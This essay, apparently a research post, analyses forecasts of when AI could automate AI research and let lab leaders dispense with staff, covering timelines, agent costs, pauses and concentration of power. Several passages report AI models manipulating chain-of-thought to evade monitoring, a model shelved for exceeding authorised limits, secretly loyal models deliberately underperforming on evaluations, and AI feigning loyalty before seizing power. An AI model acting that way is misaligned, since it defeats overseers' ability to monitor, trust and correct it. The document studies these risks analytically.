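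The "2027" in the table is also not quite a forecast that leaders could dismiss everyone that year without slowing research, because of how the milestone is defined. Lifland and colleagues say a lab has roughly reached the superhuman researcher when it would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best researchers without any AI. This compares AI alone with humans alone, so a lab could pass the test and still slow down noticeably when its staff left, although the slowdown should be smaller than at the automated coder milestone.

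### Why the dates jumped in November

The main cause was METR's investigation of Anthropic. AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in METR's 1.9-fold speed-up, which by itself would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one. In August, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

The forecasters then tried several ways of dating the superhuman researcher:

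| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of the feedback by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
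| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution then grew more slowly than in most of the runs that reached 1.7.

Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's employees or Anthropic's own ratings, so if Anthropic is unusual or its figures are misleading, most of the dates are wrong. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives reasons for caution. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. One explanation is that the benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks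 less than its rivals do.

If the right figure is 1.4 and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is making progress about 1.3 times as fast. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so the result would hardly have surprised him. The 80% is also a guess. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

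The move towards earlier dates seems right, because METR's central estimate is still the best available and the milestones concern whichever lab reaches them first, which makes Anthropic's unusual speed relevant to the forecast. But a speed-up that might be 1.3x or 3x is weak evidence that a superhuman researcher will probably arrive in a particular year, and Zvi's figure of somewhat under 50% seems easier to defend.

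### Definitions, trends and bottlenecks

Much of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2050 is due to different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when AI will outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and when most of its panel will agree that it has. The most often quoted Metaculus question also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. A frontier lab could replace its researchers with AI that meets none of these conditions. Someone could consistently expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 and the Metaculus question to resolve in 2033, but only if they believed the automated researchers would take years to master the remaining skills.

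Forecasts that sound alike can also be about different milestones. Clark gives a 60% chance by the end of 2028 and Greenblatt gives 30%. But Clark's milestone requires only an AI that can build a successor, however slowly, while Greenblatt's requires a lab to keep about 95% of its pace after losing everyone. They may therefore disagree much less than they appear to.

Forecasters who define a milestone the same way often extrapolate different trends. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland changed his to 4.5. AI Futures Project gives this as one reason their automated coder dates moved about a year and a half earlier. The other reasons were that three new models continued the fast trend and that Kokotajlo lowered the task horizon he requires for an automated coder.

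Naam, who thinks these forecasters are extrapolating the wrong data, relies on figures from real work at OpenAI and Google. He uses little from Anthropic because it hasn't released equally detailed figures. The November forecasts rely mainly on evidence from Anthropic. The two sides are therefore partly describing different companies, and neither can properly check whether its conclusion holds at the companies the other describes. OpenAI's success rates seem to be good evidence against an automated coder in the next few months. They are weaker evidence about late 2027, because the rates for tasks lasting hours have been rising quickly.

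Forecasters also make different allowances for bottlenecks. Lifland's dates are later than the model's because data might be scarce and because he expects the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. Halstead wonders whether coding agents will be held back by their judgement and their ability to do what people intend, which may improve more slowly than their technical skill. He lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. To allow for steps the model leaves out, he also assumed in a quarter of his simulations that getting from an automated coder to AI that beats the top experts takes at least six months.

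Forecasts with later medians also tend to be more uncertain. Compute and human labour are likely to grow more slowly in later years, so if a milestone doesn't arrive during the present boom, the remaining probability is spread over many years. The forecasters at AI Futures Project therefore expected to become more confident if new data shortened their timelines, and possibly less confident if it lengthened them.

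### What pauses do to the dates

Until August, it was unclear whether AI Futures Project's dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. Since then, the forecasts have been for development as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects a slowdown would expect later dates than those in the table.

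How much a slowdown delays a milestone depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose that in December 2026 the leading labs, working at full speed, are nine months from building a superhuman AI researcher. A two-month halt at all of them would delay it from September to November 2027. If they instead worked at half speed until they reached the milestone, it would arrive in mid-2028. If only one lab stopped, the date might not change, because another lab could get there first.

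The pauses of 2026 were mostly of the last kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in some of the training of its latest models, and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September the company again paused training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. These pauses seem to have delayed the company by a couple of months at most, far less than the uncertainty in any of the forecasts.

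Withholding a release affects the dates even less, because a lab can keep using the model for its own research. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models drove the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. The exception is a model that the lab is afraid to use. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests, and a sensible lab would be reluctant to give such a model thousands of research jobs. In the longer run, a lab that releases less also earns less money, which leaves it less to spend on chips.

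An industry-wide slowdown would matter much more. Amodei called for one in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. There is little public sign yet that the call has slowed training. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei published a second essay in December on what he thinks legislation should include. If development did slow, staff would keep their leverage for longer because the labs would still need them.

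### Company targets, and who gains from short dates

OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target. It is evidence that the company thinks the goal is within reach and is spending money on it, but a company can set a target it has only a modest chance of meeting. OpenAI can also decide for itself whether it has succeeded.

Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had been more precise and had said what should happen along the way. To make the prediction testable, Redwood wrote its own timeline, in which AI R&D is automated a month before most remote office work.

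With early 2027 almost here, Redwood's doubts look justified, since neither Anthropic's August ratings nor METR's November findings showed AI research proceeding without people. The AI Futures Model's date of February 2027 would make the first half of the prediction nearly correct, but it is the earliest date its developers got from any method they tried.

Companies that sell AI benefit from forecasts that these milestones will come soon. Investors will pay more for a company whose product might soon do most office work. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report, and ETV Bharat notes that METR did its review while Anthropic was preparing for its stock market debut. Such forecasts also help a lab recruit researchers who want to be there when the milestones are reached. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and a company worried about regulation might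 prefer people to think that AI is decades from replacing anyone.

Critics of the labs have their own reasons to favour short dates. Lifland and colleagues used their new forecast to call for an urgent pause, which would be harder to justify if the milestone were fifteen years away. They published the post quickly because of that urgency and warned that it might contain modelling errors. This doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to forecasts that show their inputs, as theirs do, than to an executive's unexplained date.

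### How earlier forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and Todd underestimated it too. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months.

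Stretching OpenAI's target in the same way gives a range from March 2028 to early 2031, counting from September 2026. This is only a rule of thumb from a short and unusually fast period. Still, the record is a good reason to give the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters less weight on this subject than their general reputation suggests.

*AI 2027* has done fairly well for such a detailed scenario. It wasn't quite a central forecast when it came out. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in. By August the range was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they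 combined them. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Some of the scenario's political predictions were wrong. It had China merging its AI projects into one in mid-2026, but by August there was no sign of this.

The forecast in *AI 2027* that matters most for replacing staff is how much AI would speed up research. In August, this speed-up was among the measures furthest behind schedule. In November, the same forecasters concluded from METR's report that it was five months ahead. AI can't have improved that much in three months, so most of the change must come from better, or at least different, information about what was already happening inside one company. Another investigation, at OpenAI for example, could move the dates by a year or more in either direction.

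Lifland's record shows how hard it is to correct for a model's mistakes. In 2025 his model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he didn't trust the model and forecast 2030 instead. In August 2026 he thought 2030 had been the better forecast. If a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, both dates were too late. Cotra and Greenblatt have also underestimated progress at least once this year, on the task horizon and on the speed-up from AI.

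These errors were all about how capable or useful AI would be by a certain date. No forecast date for a lab doing without its researchers has passed yet, though Anthropic's is about to. There is therefore almost no record of how well anyone predicts when very capable AI will be able to replace a lab's staff.

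## What a leader needs besides capable AI to do without staff

Even a forecaster who got the date of a milestone exactly right could be wrong about when a lab's leaders stop needing their staff, because several other things also have to be true. The argument from the milestone to independence goes roughly like this:

1. AI can do every task that the lab needs in order to advance.
2. The lab has enough compute to run the AI workers as well as their experiments.
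3. The leaders can tell that AI has become good enough.
4. They can rely on the AI's work without expert employees to check it.
5. Losing the staff slows the lab by so little that it stays ahead of its rivals for as long as the leaders need.
6. So the leaders can do without their technical staff.

This leaves out whether the leaders have the authority to dismiss everyone, which depends on boards, owners and the law.

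### The tasks a lab can't skip

A leader would still need staff if AI could do most of the work but not some essential part of it. Epoch AI's list of AI R&D work has over sixty tasks. If sixty of them were essential and AI had an independent 99% chance of being good enough at each, it would have only about a 55% chance of being good enough at all sixty.

The real chance should be higher, because a better model usually improves at many tasks at once. Leaders in a hurry could also drop many tasks. They could stop publishing papers, keep last year's serving code and put off building new internal tools. Contractors could do some of the remaining work, such as maintaining ordinary data centre hardware.

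A contractor who can rescue a frontier training run is much harder to find, but a lab would need one less often if it switched to smaller runs with well-tested methods, which fail less often. Progress would be slower, but it wouldn't stop. So fewer tasks are strictly essential than a list of today's work suggests, although avoiding the ones AI can't do may slow the lab a lot.

### What the replacements cost

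OpenAI's researchers already use a great deal of AI. Its figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and value their daily use at the prices customers pay:

| | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Just over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Just over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

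The August figures come from OpenAI's first report and the later ones from its second, as TechRadar describes it.

OpenAI compares agents with employees by time and doesn't publish a comparison of their costs. In August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures only how long the agents run, and doesn't show that they do the work of three extra researchers for each human one.

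The spending figures allow a rough comparison of what agents and researchers cost. If the top tenth of researchers each use at least $23,000 of AI a day and the next 40% at least $2,400, the average across all researchers is at least $3,260 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. In October each researcher's agents ran for about 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, so an hour of agent time costs at least about $70. If a researcher costs the lab $1 million a year, or $500 per hour worked, an agent at $70 an hour could take seven times as long on a task and still cost no more.

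Labour costs therefore don't look like much of an obstacle, but a shortage of chips might be. Suppose a lab had to triple its number of agents to replace its 1,000 researchers. Its bill for agents would rise from $1.2 billion a year to $3.6 billion, and the salaries it saved would cover only $1 billion of the increase. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, monitoring agents can take about 20% as much compute as running them, which could add another $700 million.

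These figures are probably too high, because list prices include a profit margin that a lab doesn't pay on its own models. A rich lab might be able to pay even these amounts. But new chips take time to buy and install, so at first the lab would have to take many of its existing chips from experiments or paying customers. OpenAI's researchers already seem willing to give up quite a lot of experiments to keep their agents, but people direct those agents.

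The two coding milestones limit the AI to 5% of the lab's compute, but Clark's milestone, an AI that can build its own successor, has no such limit. A lab could reach it with a system that used half its chips, and its leaders would have to wait until the system needed less compute before they could use it to replace people. In July, METR (2026) described a measure that could help track this, called the expenditure horizon. It expresses AI's capabilities as an amount of money, counting the cost of experiments as well as labour.

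### Knowing when AI is ready

Leaders won't automatically find out when AI becomes able to run their lab, because no one hands a whole lab over to AI that might be barely able to run it.

Even the present speed-up is hard to measure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who said AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably have thought that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before.

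Leaders can see unreleased models, so they know more than outsiders. They can also ask their employees, but Infobae reports that METR regarded Anthropic's internal polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers. Even careful answers would only show how much AI helps employees, not what it would achieve without them.

Leaders could find out more without dismissing anyone. The lab could give a group of agents 5% of its compute, forbid employees to help, and see whether the agents could take a small model from the first ideas to a finished product. The lab would lose a small part of its progress, whereas it could lose nearly all of it in a full handover. Success with a small model would leave some doubt about a frontier one, but the leaders could repeat the test with larger models. They wouldn't have to tell the staff the results. Forethought suggests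 that leaders could also hide the AI's abilities from outsiders by instructing a model that is secretly loyal to them to do badly on evaluations.

Dismissing people too early is also a worse mistake than dismissing them too late. A leader who waits too long pays some unnecessary salaries, while one who acts too soon may permanently lose the best researchers to a rival. Cautious leaders would therefore keep their staff for some time after they stopped needing them. During this period, the staff's threat to leave would be weaker than either side realised, and carrying it out could be a serious mistake. If the lab kept most of its speed after a walkout, its leaders would learn that they could do without the staff, without having risked firing anyone.

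### Work that no expert has checked

Leaders without expert staff have to worry that the AI's work may be wrong and that the AI may be trying to do something other than what they asked.

One of the main checks on the second problem is getting weaker. Labs monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says the company can rely on this monitoring less and less. Advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate what they write in the chain of thought, and models can sometimes finish complicated tasks without writing out any reasoning. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress.

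AI reviewers could take over some of the checking. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a lab's code each day, of which ten are harmful. A reviewer that catches 90% of the harmful changes lets one through. But if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may have the same blind spots. If it can't recognise half of the harmful changes and catches 90% of the others, five or six get through each day. More copies would hardly help, because they would all miss the same five. The lab would do better to use another company's model, or an older one that the staff had studied thoroughly before they left.

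Leaders could also hire outside auditors to check whether a model has hidden objectives. Forethought recommends giving auditors access to the inside of the model, its training data and, ideally, the training code with a detailed history of changes. An honest leader could agree to this, but a leader planning something that auditors would report could not, and also couldn't ask staff to check whether the AI was faithfully carrying out the plan. So the leaders with the strongest reason to get rid of their staff would find it hardest to know whether the AI was obeying them. Forethought warns that a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal might succeed at first, until the AI seized power for itself.

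A leader can dismiss the people who check the AI's work even without a good reason to trust the AI, and the lab might run for months before the damage became obvious. The difficulty of trusting AI should therefore restrain sensible leaders for quite a long time, but not reckless ones.

### How long a six-month lead lasts

Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its only close rival, both are moving at the same speed, and losing its staff would slow the lab by 25%. After the staff leave, the lab makes nine months of progress in a year while the rival makes twelve. The lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month, so it lasts

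6 / 0.25 = 24 months

That is plenty of time for some purposes. A leader could carry out a one-year plan and still be three months ahead at the end, but would eventually fail if the goal were to keep the best model in the world.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. In the table, 100 is the rival's original speed, and the lead is six months of progress at that speed.

| What happens | Lab's speed without staff | Rival's speed | How long the lead lasts |
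|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 75 | 100 | 24 months |
| The rival hires some of the departing staff and speeds up by 10% | 75 | 110 | 17 months |
| Better AI makes both companies twice as fast | 150 | 200 | 12 months |
| The lab's AI is better, and would make it 20% faster than the rival if it kept its staff | 90 | 100 | 5 years |

The third row shows why faster progress may not help a leader who wants to dismiss staff. If both companies progress twice as fast, the rival closes the same gap in half the time. But a lab with better AI may also improve its AI faster. If that advantage made the leader a third faster than its rival, it could lose a quarter of its speed by dismissing staff and still keep its lead.

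A leader can also try to extend the lead. Forethought lists buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects. It also thinks a government could give one project a lead of many years by bringing frontier AI development under central control. With no rival left, leaders could accept a much larger slowdown than 25%.

### Keeping fifty people out of a thousand

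Leaders may not need to replace everyone. If better AI lets a lab run with fifty people instead of a thousand, and the leaders can find fifty who will cooperate, the other 950 can't stop them by refusing.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how the group of people who matter inside a lab could shrink to about this size. Many employees can now use the newest models, often with few safeguards, because they need them for their work. That could change as models become more dangerous and labs restrict who may use them, while a chief executive may demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, perhaps by arguing that it improves productivity. It could also change once AI does the research, because the researchers will no longer need access. Senior leaders can direct more of the lab's compute to their own projects, too.

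In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a single American AI project in 2030. At first he works with dozens of human teams. After the project develops an AI that can improve itself, he gradually replaces the researchers with systems that answer only to him, so there may never be one decision that provokes the whole staff to walk out together.

Each round of cuts also lets a leader choose who stays and frees money to pay them more. A lab that used to pay 1,000 people $1 million a year each could pay 50 people $20 million each for the same total, though it may need much of that money for chips.

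The people loyal to a leader may not be the skilled ones. Suppose 5% of the thousand would support a plan that the rest oppose. The leader then has fifty people, which is enough if any fifty can do the work. But if only four people at the lab can rescue a large training run, and each has the same 5% chance of supporting the plan, the chance that at least one of them does is only about 19%. The elite researchers who put pressure on executives in 2026 were the people a leader would most want to keep. Better AI eases this problem, because a loyal but ordinary engineer with very good AI may be able to do what only a brilliant one could do before.

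### What the fifty could refuse

A lab that keeps 5% of its staff still depends on them, but some kinds of refusal by those staff would restrain its leaders much more than others.

| What the remaining people do | What they could refuse to do | How the leaders might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest training runs working | Rescue a run, which could stop the next model | Try smaller and safer runs, or use the model they have |
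| Choose research directions | Work on a particular project | Let AI choose, and accept slower progress |
| Control access to the weights | Hand over a version without safeguards, or turn off the logs | Put pressure on whoever has the necessary access |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Approve a model | Overrule them, unless the board or the law requires their approval |
| Any of these jobs | Keep quiet about what they have seen | Offer more money, or threaten to sue |

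So the fifty could probably stop or delay the next model if most of them acted together, and they could organise a walkout more easily than a thousand people could. They would have much less control over what the leaders did with a model that already worked. Security staff are the main exception, as long as the leaders can't bypass them.

Speaking out may be the staff's strongest check on a leader, because it takes only one person, but that person has to know what is happening. Forethought notes that it would now be very difficult to make a prominent AI system secretly loyal to someone without anyone noticing, partly because of the technical work involved. If AI could do that work, a leader wouldn't need to ask any of the staff for help, and they couldn't expose a plan they had never heard about. A small staff watching tens of thousands of agents would be quite likely to miss it.

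The fifty also have a reason to use their power early. Forethought points out that someone who had seized power could later replace even their closest allies with AI. Employees who help build the next model may likewise be building their own replacement. They may see this coming, but each might still prefer $20 million a year to being the first to object.

How well a small staff restrains a leader therefore depends largely on who picks them. If the chief executive can choose all fifty and dismiss any of them, they provide little protection. They would provide much more if the board appointed the head of security and outsiders could read the logs. Forethought also wants labs to give many people inside the project, auditors and different branches of government access to their AI's general abilities, so that access isn't limited to a few executives.

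### Which milestone comes closest

Leaders could still depend on their staff after AI R&D is fully automated. They might lack the chips to run enough of their AI, not realise how capable it is, or be unable to trust it. A close rival could also make even a small slowdown from losing staff too damaging. But leaders might not need full automation to act without most of their staff. Once they can keep the lab going with a few dozen people they have chosen, the rest of the staff can no longer stop it.

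Of the named milestones, the superhuman AI researcher comes closest to ending the leaders' need for technical staff. It can do the whole research job at a price the lab can afford, so leaders could dismiss nearly everyone with little or no slowdown. They would still have to recognise that they had such an AI and decide whether to trust it. A lab with an automated coder could still badly need its engineers and researchers.

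The staff as a whole could lose their leverage somewhat earlier, after AI becomes a superhuman coder but before it becomes a superhuman AI researcher. Leaders would then depend mainly on the people who choose experiments and judge the results. If a lab needs several hundred people for that, the staff keep much of their power until AI develops research taste, but if thirty are enough, the staff may lose most of it while AI still can't do research without people.
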